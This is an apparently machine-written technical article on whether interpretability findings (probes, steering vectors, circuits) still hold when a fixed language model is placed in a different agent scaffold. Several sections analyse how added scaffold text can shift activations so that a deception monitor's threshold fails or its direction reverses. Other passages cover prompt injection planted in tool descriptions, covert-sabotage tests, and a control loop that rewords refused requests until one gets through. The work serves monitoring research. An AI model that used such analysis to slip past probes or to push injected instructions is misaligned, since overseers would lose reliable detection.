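# How Tools, Memory and Scaffolding Affect Whether Interpretability Findings Stay Valid

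## What a scaffold is and what an interpretability finding claims

Interpretability research looks inside a trained language model for structures that explain its behaviour. A typical finding is an internal signal that rises when a request is harmful, or a small set of components that together recall a fact. Researchers made most of these findings on short prompts. But companies often run language models as agents, inside software called a scaffold, which gives the model tools, stored notes and long histories and calls it repeatedly until a task is finished. Engineers often revise the scaffold without changing the model, and a finding made before a revision may or may not hold after it.

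Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant and monitors it with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers and flags signs of deception. The company tested the probe on chat prompts and found that it separated honest replies from deceptive ones. Later the company gives the same model a web browser and a memory file. Because the model hasn't been retrained, the company doesn't think to retest the probe.

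The model now reads different text. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for one such feature, gives the example of a support ticket. Turning the feature on adds an instruction in capital letters to the model's prompt, telling it to view the memory directory before doing anything else. The model requests the directory, and the application returns a listing with two files, one of customer-service guidelines and one of refund policies. The model requests the guidelines, and the application returns their text with line numbers. When the model turns to the ticket, its input already contains an instruction, two requests and two results, none of which resemble anything in the company's test prompts. A browser adds far more unfamiliar text, because web pages are long and strangers write them.

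Whether the old test still counts as evidence depends on what it showed, and explaining that requires some background on how language models work.

### Weights, activations and context

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are numbers learned during training. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input on the way to an output. A fixed model is one whose weights do not change, though its activations still vary with the input.

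Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the standard equations. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and every layer then adds two things to it:

x(next layer) = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, which every component reads from and adds to. The feedforward block handles each position separately, so one piece of text can affect the processing of another only through attention. At each position, attention scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from those positions according to their shares. A line in a memory file can therefore alter the vector at a token thousands of positions later. Because the shares have a fixed total, a long tool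 result can also reduce the attention given to other text.

The context window is the text that a model can read at once. Models also use tools through this window. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request (the tool call), other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. Web pages, memory files and users' questions all reach the model as tokens.

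### What the findings claim

Five methods produce most of the findings in this field.

A probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, fitted to a layer's activations to predict a labelled property. If it classifies new examples well, the property is decodable from that layer. Zhang and colleagues caution that the model may still not use the property.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model's behaviour one way. They usually compute it by taking the average activation over prompts that elicit the behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that elicit its opposite, so both sets of prompts are part of its definition.

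Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run and measures how the output changes. In a well-known demonstration, researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored single activations from a clean run to see which ones made the model predict "Seattle" again.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers count a circuit as faithful if the model still produces the behaviour when they disable everything outside the circuit. According to the survey, a circuit is always relative to a behaviour, a way of scoring that behaviour and a contrast between two kinds of input.

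A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. Its dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Training uses activations from a particular body of text, and penalises the SAE for inaccurate reconstruction and for using many features at once.

Each of these definitions refers to a set of inputs, which people tend to leave out when they state the result. For example, "This direction is the refusal direction" sounds like a claim about the model on any input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through this case. If a classifier predicts from a layer whether the model will refuse a request, the evidence supports the claim that refusal is decodable there. If replacing the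 activation changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the same restriction when it describes patching and steering as tests of whether internal variables matter for a behaviour "on a specified distribution".

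This matters even to researchers who would find it pedantic. Joshi and colleagues discuss a "pragmatic" school that judges interpretability by whether it works on measurable tasks. Pragmatists also need to know when a method that worked on one set of inputs will work on another, and a scaffold change is a large and sudden change of inputs.

### The five parts of a scaffold

Many papers use "harness" instead of "scaffold". *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which describes a system for running small models on a laptop, treats the two words as names for the same layer of software. There is no universally accepted definition, but the useful ones all place the scaffold outside the model's weights. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the "non-parametric scaffolding" that governs how a fixed model operates as an agent.

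Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) split the scaffold into five parts in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They built three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 complete scaffolds for the same tasks. The table shows the plainest version of each part and one altered version.

| Part | What it decides | Plain version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions | Role and rules stated directly | The same rules set inside a story with a role to play |
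| Tool interface | Which tools the model sees, and under what names | Descriptive names such as "execute_bash" | Opaque identifiers, with decoy tools mixed in |
| Observations | How tool results come back | Raw output | Output with added tags for exit code, process ID and duration |
| Context management | How much history stays in view | All of it | The three latest turns, with a summary of the rest in a separate file |
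| Workflow | The order of work | Free | A plan first, then a progress check every three steps |

The company's browser changes the tool interface and the observations. Its memory file changes both of those and the system prompt, and usually context management too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads memory files as context at the start of every conversation, but nothing forces the model to follow them. Scaffolds also remove text. Anthropic's context editing feature deletes old tool results as the context window fills up, so something the model read at step 5 may be gone by step 50.

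The scaffold's effect on behaviour is easiest to see in benchmark scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly under ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and 84% under a scaffold that split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

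That 28-point gap is the largest in the study, but it leaves out runs that hit a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was only 6 points. The ReAct version also had different tools (a full web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), so the loop and the tools changed together. The two scaffolds that shared a tool set helped Opus by nearly the same amount over ReAct (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds, across both difficulty levels). Most of the gap is therefore between scaffolds with different tools, and it would be a mistake to credit it all to planning. The comparison still shows how much a whole scaffold can affect a fixed model's performance.

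Other groups report gaps of similar size or larger. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues let three models revise their own scaffolds with weights frozen, and pass rates rose by as much as 40.6 percentage points. Wang and Huang scored one small model at 0.821 under their own system and 0.271 under the best of three rivals, on a benchmark they also wrote. Bai and colleagues mostly report results from retrained models, but they also tested models without retraining. On one benchmark, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 18.1 across 18 of their scaffolds and 33.9 inside Claude Code, while a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family moved only from 34.8 to 37.6. Scaffolds may not generally matter less for larger models, since Starace predicted that pattern but found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions.

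A scaffold that greatly affects task success may not affect other measures as much. Starace cites a study by Gringras, with 62,808 observations on six frontier models, in which scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same.

Benchmark scores are also indirect evidence about activations. The tool-call counts from Starace's experiment are more direct. Averaged over the five models on the harder questions, ReAct produced 22.0 tool calls per attempt, the planner-actor-rater scaffold 8.8, and a scaffold that wrote a plan and then executed it 6.4. Each call and its result go into the text that the model reads next, so the same model read quite different text on the same question depending on the scaffold.

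### A fixed function on changing inputs

Write x for everything in the context window and a for the activations at some layer. Then

a = f(x)

where f is the function that the weights define. Joshi and colleagues write it layer by layer, with each layer's activations a function of the previous layer's and the first layer's input equal to x. The scaffold appears nowhere in f. It assembles x from the task, its own instructions, the results of tools and whatever it has kept of the history.

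Apart from rounding errors, the same input x gives the same activations a, whichever scaffold produced x. If the company fed an old chat transcript to its model today, token for token, the probe would give the same score as before. So it is true that adding a browser "does not change the model", but it does change which inputs the model receives.

In an agent these changes build on one another. An unusual question usually harms only a chatbot's answer to that question, but an agent's output at one step becomes part of its input at the next, together with whatever its tools returned. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes a cascade in which an early misreading of the request can set off the wrong chain of tool calls, and the errors compound. A renamed tool at step 2 can lead to a completely different x by step 20.

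A fixed function can perform different computations on different inputs. The attention shares and the activity of each unit in the feedforward blocks depend on the input, so different inputs engage different parts of the same network. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 270 very small models trained to judge strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also properly nested, so a model could do equally well by counting or by checking the nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings with equal numbers of each parenthesis in an impossible order, such as one that begins with a closing parenthesis.

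Many models counted, others checked the nesting, and a few looked only at the first symbol. Those few can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the incorrect ones wrong. The researchers hypothesize that the rule was left over from early training and that the finished model suppressed it only on familiar inputs. Someone who analyzed only familiar strings would have had little reason to suspect the rule was there.

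The same experiments tested causal findings. The effect of disabling an attention head on familiar strings correlated only weakly with the effect of disabling it on unfamiliar ones, but heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings still did so on unfamiliar ones 77% of the time. These models have one to three layers and were tested on a toy task, so we can't infer from these figures how often findings fail in a large agent. But the experiments do show that a component can matter on one set of inputs and hardly at all on another, even when every weight is fixed.

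An interpretability finding is therefore a claim about f on a set of inputs. For the company's probe, the claim is that when x comes from a set D, the probe's reading of f(x) usually correctly indicates whether the reply is deceptive. The browser and the memory file replace D with a different set, D′. Accuracy on D implies nothing about accuracy on D′ without a further assumption about how the two sets are related.

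It does not imply failure either. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, using broad data that ranged from curated conversations to complete agent runs. On long agent transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, the best probes beat far more expensive monitors that had no access to activations. This is encouraging for efforts to make D broad enough to include D′. But the probes were also more expressive than usual, so the breadth of the data may not fully explain the result.

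### Four ways a finding can stop holding

When a finding fails after a scaffold change, one of four things has happened, or several at once.

- The readout moves. The model still represents the property, but at another position, along a somewhat different direction or at a different baseline level, and the old probe misses it. For example, a probe built to read the last token of a user's question now reads the last token of a web page.
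- The direction comes to mean something else. The activation looks as it always did but now accompanies a different property. For example, a direction that marked harmful requests in chat also responds when an agent reads a news report about a crime.
- Another mechanism does the work. The behaviour is the same and its cause is different. For example, "Seattle" now arrives in a search result and the model copies it, while the components that used to recall it sit idle.
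- The finding stays true but no longer settles the behaviour. For example, a steering vector still makes the model refuse, but the control code answers every refusal with a reworded request until one gets through.

A probe's accuracy can drop because the readout has moved or because the meaning has changed, and the two call for different responses. If the readout has moved, the information is still there, and refitting the probe on new examples should recover it. This is the first possibility to consider for the probe failures on very long contexts that a later section covers. If the meaning has changed, the same activation now supports a different conclusion. In the extreme case, also covered later, a direction reverses, and moving the probe's threshold can't fix that.

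The idle recall components can mislead researchers in a different way, because the agent still answers "Seattle" and there may be no visible error. Someone who used the circuit to predict the agent's mistakes, or edited it to correct a false belief, would discover that the circuit was idle only when the search result and the stored fact disagreed.

In the case of the repeated refusals, the interpretability research is still correct. Its claim was about a single pass through the model, but the outcome now depends on many passes and on the ordinary code that runs between them. No improvement in the steering vector's measured effect on one reply would answer the company's question.

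All four leave f unchanged, but retraining changes it. *EvoIn* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair (M, H), where M is the model and H is its scaffold. Changing the scaffold takes (M, H) to (M, H\*), and fine-tuning takes it to (M\*, H). After fine-tuning, even an identical transcript can produce different activations, so a finding about M is at best a hypothesis about M\*. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses the separate problem of when a claim about one model's circuits carries over to another.

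Changes to the scaffold and changes to the weights can overlap. Dou and colleagues improved a scaffold, recorded the model working inside it, and fine-tuned the model on the recordings. When they skipped a step that removed references to the improved scaffold, the fine-tuned model kept citing instructions and tools that no longer existed, because its weights had picked up traces of the scaffold. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the scaffold or the weights changed. Starace could tie most of the models in the GAIA study to a dated or otherwise fixed version, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had only a preview name, with no guarantee that the weights behind it would stay the same.

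## How instructions and tool descriptions change a fixed model's activations

### From scaffold text to shifted activations

When the customer-service company turns on its memory feature, the prompt gains an instruction to view the memory directory first. A word in the customer's message, such as "refund", comes later in the prompt. It still starts from the same vector as before, but its activations begin to differ at the first attention step.

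The attention shares at "refund" depend on the dot product of a query, computed at "refund", with a key, computed at each earlier token. What attention mixes in from each token is a third vector, its value. Once the instruction is in the prompt, its tokens' values enter the mix at "refund" and change the result. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, call the resulting difference the context vector:

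δ = A(C, x) − A(C without Y, x)

Here x is the token "refund", C is the whole context, Y is the added text and A is the output of attention. In a simplified form of attention without the softmax, which turns scores into shares, δ is the sum of (key · query) × value over the added tokens. The effect of an added token on a later one therefore depends on how well its key matches the later token's query, so the same instruction shifts "refund" and "the" by different amounts.

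This difference enters the residual stream, so the next layer starts from an altered vector. The instruction also changes the activations at the tokens between it and "refund", and through them it affects later layers indirectly. At any given layer, the total effect is a difference d between the activation with the scaffold text and the activation without it.

A scaffold usually places the names and descriptions of its tools before the conversation so, like instructions, they can alter the activations at every later token, even if the model never calls a tool.

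People sometimes say that a prompt "reprograms" a model, and Dherin and colleagues give a precise version of this. Write a for the attention output without the added text, and W for the first weight matrix of the feedforward block. Then

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), where ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Deleting the text and adding ΔW to the weights gives exactly the same output as keeping the text, although with the residual connections of a real transformer, a vector has to change too. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the design of Google's Gemma models. But ΔW depends on a and δ, so every token needs a different one, and Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes any of them. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for steering. For one fixed query, a vector that depends on that query can be added at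 a single position to reproduce the attention output that an extra prompt token would give. So two computations can have the same output even when only one of them happens in the model.

### How large the shift is, and its shape

In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), Usama and Chang measured the effect of 20 system prompts on 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran the same 100 queries with and without each prompt and compared the activations layer by layer, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1. They counted a layer as changed if the score fell below 0.95. Averaged over prompts, the share of changed layers ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

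The share of layers that changed depended heavily on the type of instruction. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50% of layers on average, and formatting instructions changed 45%. Safety instructions changed 7%, barely more than the 5% for near-empty prompts, even though the safety instructions were slightly longer than the persona prompts. To check that the changed layers affected behaviour, Usama and Chang replaced activations in the five most-changed layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the output more than the same replacement in the five least-changed layers.

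A safety instruction could change a probe's scores even where CKA barely moves, because CKA subtracts the average activation before it compares anything. If a prompt added the same vector to every token, for example, CKA would stay at exactly 1 while the probe's scores could change a lot. Usama and Chang's classifier points to this possibility, since it identified the category of system prompt from the difference in activations at every layer, with 97.8% accuracy on average, including layers where CKA had barely moved. They also found that safety prompts and a prompt removing all restrictions had nearly identical CKA profiles, and inferred that both engage the same pathways. But those profiles only measure how much each layer changed, not in which direction, so opposite shifts could produce the same profile.

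Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested how complicated a formula must be to turn a model's activations under one prompt into its activations under another. Adding one constant vector explained the largest share of the change in their six models. But they needed an affine map, which also mixes the activation's dimensions, to nearly reproduce which inputs were close together and which were far apart under the second prompt. The change was larger in deeper layers. They measured only the last token of short prompts, and the change can differ at other tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, fed a model the same reply with and without a prompt that elicits flattery and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A constant d is therefore a reasonable but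 rough first approximation.

### Replacing scaffold text with a trained shift

If scaffold text works by shifting activations, perhaps one could delete the text and keep the shift. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Harness*, tried this. They froze a model and trained a small addition to the output of every layer:

x̃ = x + λα U φ(D x)

Here x is the residual stream after the layer. D compresses it to 8 numbers, φ is a simple function applied to those numbers, and U expands them back to full width. α is a fixed scale, and λ is a strength that an operator can change at run time. The operator can also restrict the shift to prompt tokens or to generated tokens. The shift depends on x, but within each layer it stays inside the same 8 dimensions (hence "rank 8"). The trained numbers are roughly 0.03% to 0.04% of the model's parameters.

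The model generated the training data itself by answering questions with a short instruction in the prompt, such as to break the problem into numbered steps. For tasks with written answers, Li and colleagues kept the correct answers and trained the shift until the same model produced similar ones without the instruction. They screened 49 combinations of instruction, model and task and found 10 in which the instruction clearly helped. In 8 of those 10, the shift recovered at least half of the instruction's gain, a criterion they had registered in advance.

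In some settings, the shift worked better than the instruction text. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Qwen3-4B solved about 4% unaided, 41% with the instruction to work in steps, and 66% with the shift trained from that instruction. The shift's advantage is less surprising given that it was trained only on correct answers, which are better than the instruction's typical output. The models also started near zero on MBPP because they rarely produced code that the test could extract, a problem that many kinds of training on well-formed answers might fix. Four of the eight successes are on MBPP.

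The controls are better evidence that the shift reproduced a particular instruction's effect on behaviour. Shifts trained on answers from the wrong instruction produced neither the gains nor the behaviour. An addition of the same size trained on the answer key raised scores but didn't make the model work in steps, whereas the step-by-step shift raised the average number of steps from 0 to 4.6, compared with 4.5 for the written instruction. Shifts trained from instructions that lowered scores also lowered them. Telling Llama-3.2-1B to verify its work cut its score on school maths problems by 10.7 points, and the shift trained from that instruction cut it by 6.7.

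In Li and colleagues' results, soft prompts (trained vectors placed in front of the input) beat the shift in three of the eight successful settings. They therefore overstate the shift's advantage when they write that soft prompts did worse wherever the two could be compared.

Li and colleagues tested complete agent scaffolds differently. They recorded a model working inside a scaffold and trained the shift on the model's steps from successful attempts. On 95 questions from ToolHop, which require chains of tool calls, Qwen3-4B answered 60.0% correctly with both the scaffold and the shift, five more questions than with the scaffold alone. A LoRA of the same size, a common way to train small changes to the weights, gained nothing. Without the scaffold, the shift still added 9.5 points. These numbers don't measure how much of the scaffold's own effect the shift recovered, so the "8 of 10" result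 applies only to short instructions.

On SearchQA, a question-answering test with a search tool, the shift did not improve the 4-billion-parameter model's score, though it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 7.5 to 9.2 points. Results on ToolHop were stable at strengths between 0.35 and 0.70. At the highest strengths, the share of runs that ended in a valid answer fell from 100% to 28%, but only when the shift was applied to prompt tokens. Single runs on ToolHop could also vary by five to nine questions, so the five-question gain is not far outside the noise, even with repeated runs.

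*Latent Harness* shows that a low-rank shift can reproduce much of what a short instruction does to a model's output, but not that the instruction itself acts through that shift. Some of its results suggest otherwise. Qwen3-4B gained only 8.8 points on MBPP when Li and colleagues put two instructions in one prompt, but 62.4 points when they combined the two trained shifts. If the instructions worked by adding these shifts, the two gains should have been similar. In another case, an instruction to consult the test's required format lowered scores on science questions by 19.3 points, while a shift trained from the same instruction on a different task raised them by 6.7.

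Heyman and Vandeputte compared steered activations directly with prompted ones. Steering with a constant vector at one layer could produce the desired trait, but it left the activations at that layer further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. They also trained single-direction shifts to make models follow formatting instructions. Phi-3-mini followed 63% of the instructions with a shift trained to match the prompted output, and 29% with one trained to match the prompted activations. Li and colleagues trained on outputs and compared scores and behaviour, so their results don't show what the text does inside the model. A company that replaced its instructions with a trained shift might get much the same replies from quite different activations, and would have to retest its probe.

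### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

The effect of a piece of text also depends on where in the scaffold it appears. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested how often ten open models followed an inserted instruction that the user had not asked for. The five models whose developers advertise training for tool use followed it in 53.3% of cases when it was in a tool's description and 6.7% when it was in a tool's output. For the other five, which were general-purpose models, the figures were 46.0% and 16.7%. Nine of the ten models followed the instruction more often when it was in the description, and Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool outputs as data.

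The evidence for this is better for the tool-trained models. The description and output figures come from separate sets of cases (50 and 24), and models followed the instructions in the output set less often even when they were in the user's own message. Syed and Yasaei kept the same tools available when they tested instructions in the user's message, because the presence of tools pushes models towards calling them, as the next section describes. By their counts, tool-trained models followed instructions in the user's message 60% of the time in the description set and 26% in the output set. Moving the instructions out of the user's message lowered these rates by about 7 points for descriptions and 19 for outputs. In the general-purpose models, the drop was larger for descriptions (44 points) than for outputs (27).

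Syed and Yasaei also trained linear probes on the activations of two of the models to distinguish prompts with an inserted instruction from harmless prompts of the same length. In Llama 3.3 70B, these probes were 95% to 99% accurate on user messages and 87% to 93% accurate on tool descriptions. But a probe trained on user messages did badly on tool descriptions, and vice versa. At layer 64 of 80, accuracy on the other type of text was 50% in one case and 55% in the other, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern.

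Using activation patching, Syed and Yasaei took the last-token activation from a tool-description prompt with an inserted instruction and put it into the harmless version. At layers 48 and 64, this moved Llama's next-token prediction towards what it would have been with the instruction present, and the opposite swap moved it towards the harmless version's prediction. Neither swap had that effect at layers 16 and 32. The activations at layer 64 therefore carried a signal that influenced the output, even though a probe trained on the other kind of text could not read it. The behavioural evidence is thin because the two versions led to different first tokens in only 6 of 50 cases. The patch switched the token in 5 of those 6, and the opposite swap restored the harmless version's token in all 6.

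Syed and Yasaei take the mismatch between probes and patching to mean that the model encodes the signal non-linearly. Their results fit a simpler explanation equally well: the signal is linear in both kinds of text but lies along a different direction in each. Patching copies the whole activation, so it would succeed either way. If the simpler explanation is right, a probe refitted on tool descriptions would detect the signal. Syed and Yasaei did not probe or patch tool outputs, so nobody knows yet what in the activations makes models respond differently to outputs and descriptions.

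### What a shift does to a linear probe

A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b from an activation h and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. If scaffold text changes h to h + d, the new score is

s′ = w·(h + d) + b = s + w·d

Only the part of d that lies along w changes the scores. A shift in that direction can therefore make the threshold useless even if it is much smaller than a harmless shift at right angles to w.

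Suppose harmless inputs have an average score of −1 and harmful ones +1, both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 0. A harmless input raises an alarm only if it scores at least two standard deviations above the harmless average, which happens 2.3% of the time. Now suppose new scaffold text adds w·d = 1 to every score. The harmless average moves to 0, the threshold, so half of all harmless inputs raise an alarm. AUROC, the chance that a random harmful input outscores a random harmless one, stays at 0.998 because all the scores moved together, so someone who checked only AUROC would miss the problem. Raising the threshold to 1 restores the original performance (a later section covers how to set thresholds).

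This repair stops working when d differs between the two classes. If the shift is d₀ for harmless inputs and d₁ for harmful ones, the gap between the two averages becomes 2 + w·(d₁ − d₀), and AUROC becomes Φ(gap / 0.707), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the table, the starting scores stay the same and the shifts vary. The last column is computed with the threshold moved so that the false alarm rate returns to 2.3%.

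| w·d, harmless | w·d, harmful | False alarms at threshold 0 | Harmful caught at threshold 0 | AUROC | Harmful caught with new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| +1 | +1 | 50% | over 99.9% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| −1 | −1 | under 0.1% | 50% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| +1 | 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 0.921 | 50% |
| +2 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.500 | 2.3% |
| +2 | −1 | 97.7% | 50% | 0.079 | under 0.1% |

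A uniform shift of −1 may be the most dangerous of these in practice, because the probe misses half of the harmful inputs and the company would notice only that false alarms have nearly stopped. In the bottom row, the direction has reversed, and harmless inputs usually score higher than harmful ones.

The shift can also vary within a class, as Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token differences suggest. If w·d averages zero but varies independently across inputs with a standard deviation of 1, neither class's average score changes, but AUROC still drops to 0.897. With an affine change like the one Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted, h becomes Mh + c, so the old probe in effect projects the original h onto Mᵀw instead of w. Refitting the probe can correct this if M is invertible.

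Researchers have measured both kinds of failure, though by changing inputs, not scaffolds. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that rewriting prompts without changing their meaning can make a harmfulness score's threshold unreliable while leaving its ranking intact, and that stronger rewrites destroy the ranking too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The clearest case of a shift that differs by class comes from ordinary typing errors. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), about three character edits per prompt lowered a probe's AUROC by only 0.55 percentage points, but harmful prompts fell below the threshold more often than harmless ones rose above it, and no new threshold could restore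 the original balance of misses and false alarms.

The customer-service company could easily measure w·d on harmless traffic by running logged conversations with and without the new scaffold text and comparing the scores. If these scores rise by 1, the scores on harmful inputs may also have risen by 1, in which case a new threshold fixes the probe. Or the harmful scores may not have changed, in which case the probe with its new threshold catches only half of the harmful inputs. Harmless traffic can't distinguish these two cases, so the company also needs to run harmful examples under the new scaffold.

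## How a model decides to call a tool, from short prompts to working agents

Each time a model with tools replies, it either writes text or calls a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces this choice to one direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers found the direction using short coding prompts, then tested it on other tools and in long agent conversations. These tests show how much of the finding still holds when the model stays the same but the text around it changes.

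### One verb, one vector

Qwen3-8B starts every tool call with a special marker. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the marker is the first token it writes when it calls a tool, so whether it calls one depends on whether the marker is the most probable first token.

The researchers needed pairs of nearly identical prompts that led to opposite decisions. Each prompt began with a scaffold containing role instructions, a description of a tool that writes files, and a template for formatting a call, followed by a programming task. Changing one verb in the task often reversed the decision. The model usually called the tool when asked to "write" a function and usually replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the decision switched, using 300 to develop the analysis and 200 to test it. Because they selected pairs with a clean switch,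 perfect scores on these pairs are less impressive than they sound.

They then patched activations from execution prompts ("write") into the matching analysis prompts ("discuss"), one layer and token at a time. Patching the verb had an effect in earlier layers, and patching the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its first output token, had an effect in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, patching the last token produced a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt. This matters because the remaining third of the layers could still attend to the word "discuss", but doing so no longer changed the decision. A 100% rate at the final layer would have been guaranteed, since that layer's activation at the last token determines the output by itself.

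The tool-call vector μ is the average difference at that point over the 300 training pairs:

μ = average of [h(execution) − h(analysis)]

Here h is the activation at layer 24 and the last token. To test μ, the researchers added it to analysis prompts and subtracted it from execution prompts. They measured the change in the marker's logit z, the raw score that the model gives a token before it computes probabilities:

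sufficiency = [z(analysis + μ) − z(analysis)] / [z(execution) − z(analysis)]

necessity = [z(execution) − z(execution − μ)] / [z(execution) − z(analysis)]

A sufficiency or necessity of 1 means the vector accounts for the whole gap between the two kinds of prompt. The average logit was 32.28 on execution prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding μ raised the analysis logit by 7.39, for a sufficiency of 1.03, and subtracting it lowered the execution logit by 7.48, for a necessity of 1.04. Adding μ also raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on execution prompts from 100% to 0%.

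"Necessity" is a slightly misleading name for the second score, because subtracting μ moves an execution prompt to roughly where analysis prompts normally are instead of erasing the direction. When the direction was erased at every layer and every token, the model still called the tool on 40% of execution prompts. The model can evidently call the tool without this direction, apparently because calling is its default.

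### Where the tendency to call comes from

The researchers removed parts of the scaffold and measured the probability of the marker on the 200 held-out tasks. They used both analysis verbs and neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process".

| Scaffold text in the prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and format template | 0.8486 | 0.0038 |
| Role and format template | 0.9521 | 0.4108 |
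| Role, filler as long as the tool description, and format template | 0.7311 | 0.1553 |
| Format template only | 1.0000 | 0.9952 |
| Role and tool description | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |

The model nearly always began a call when given only the format template, even when it was asked to discuss something and no tool was described. It almost never began one without the template. This difference is partly due to how calls were measured, because only the marker counts as a call and the template is the text that shows the marker. An attempt to call the tool in another format would not be counted.

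The tool description makes the model sensitive to the verb. With analysis verbs, the probability of a call was 0.41 without the description and 0.0038 with it. Some of this drop comes from the added length, since filler text alone lowered the probability to 0.16. So the presence of tools does make a model more likely to call them, but in this experiment the increase came from the formatting instructions, which scaffolds normally supply along with the tools. The prompt also had to contain a task. A greeting, an empty message and an unrelated question produced no calls, though the researchers tried each only once.

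Swapping the tool can reverse a verb's effect. With the file-writing tool, the model made a call for 100% of requests that began with "Write" and 4% of those that began with "Review". When the researchers replaced it with a tool for submitting reviews, the rates were 34% for "Write" and 100% for "Review". A conclusion from the first scaffold that "review" suppresses tool calls would therefore not hold after the tool changed.

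Most of the difference along μ arises in layers 20 to 23, with feedforward blocks contributing 78% and attention 22%. The researchers broke down the feedforward contribution with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that approximate what a feedforward block does as a sum of features. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on execution prompts. Switching off five of the first group, out of 655,360 features, raised calls on analysis prompts from 0% to 25.5%, while switching off randomly chosen features raised calls to 0.5%. The "tool-call vector" is therefore mostly the reverse of a signal that no tool is needed. All six other models in the study had the same imbalance between the two groups, with ratios between 1.3 and 3.3.

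Another test suggests that calling is the default. The researchers moved only the component along μ, about three quarters of the way from its execution value to its analysis value, and the model still called the tool on 58% of execution prompts. The same move in the opposite direction made it call the tool on 99.5% of analysis prompts. If the model switched between calling and not calling halfway between the two values, the 58% figure would be close to zero.

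After layer 24, three attention heads that favour the marker attend 41 to 73 percentage points more to the format template on execution prompts than on analysis prompts. Adding the vector μ to analysis prompts restored nearly all of these heads' support for the marker. The vector therefore seems to work partly through the scaffold's text, which is a reason to retest it when that text changes.

### Over-calling

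As expected, a default towards calling tools produces unnecessary calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on When2Call, a benchmark in which the right move is sometimes to ask for a missing detail or to admit that no tool fits. The models were right on 92% to 99% of the questions that needed a call, but on only 2% to 42% of those that didn't.

Shi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that accompany calling and features that accompany asking for information. For each prompt they computed a margin m, the average activation of the first group minus that of the second, and fitted

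P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

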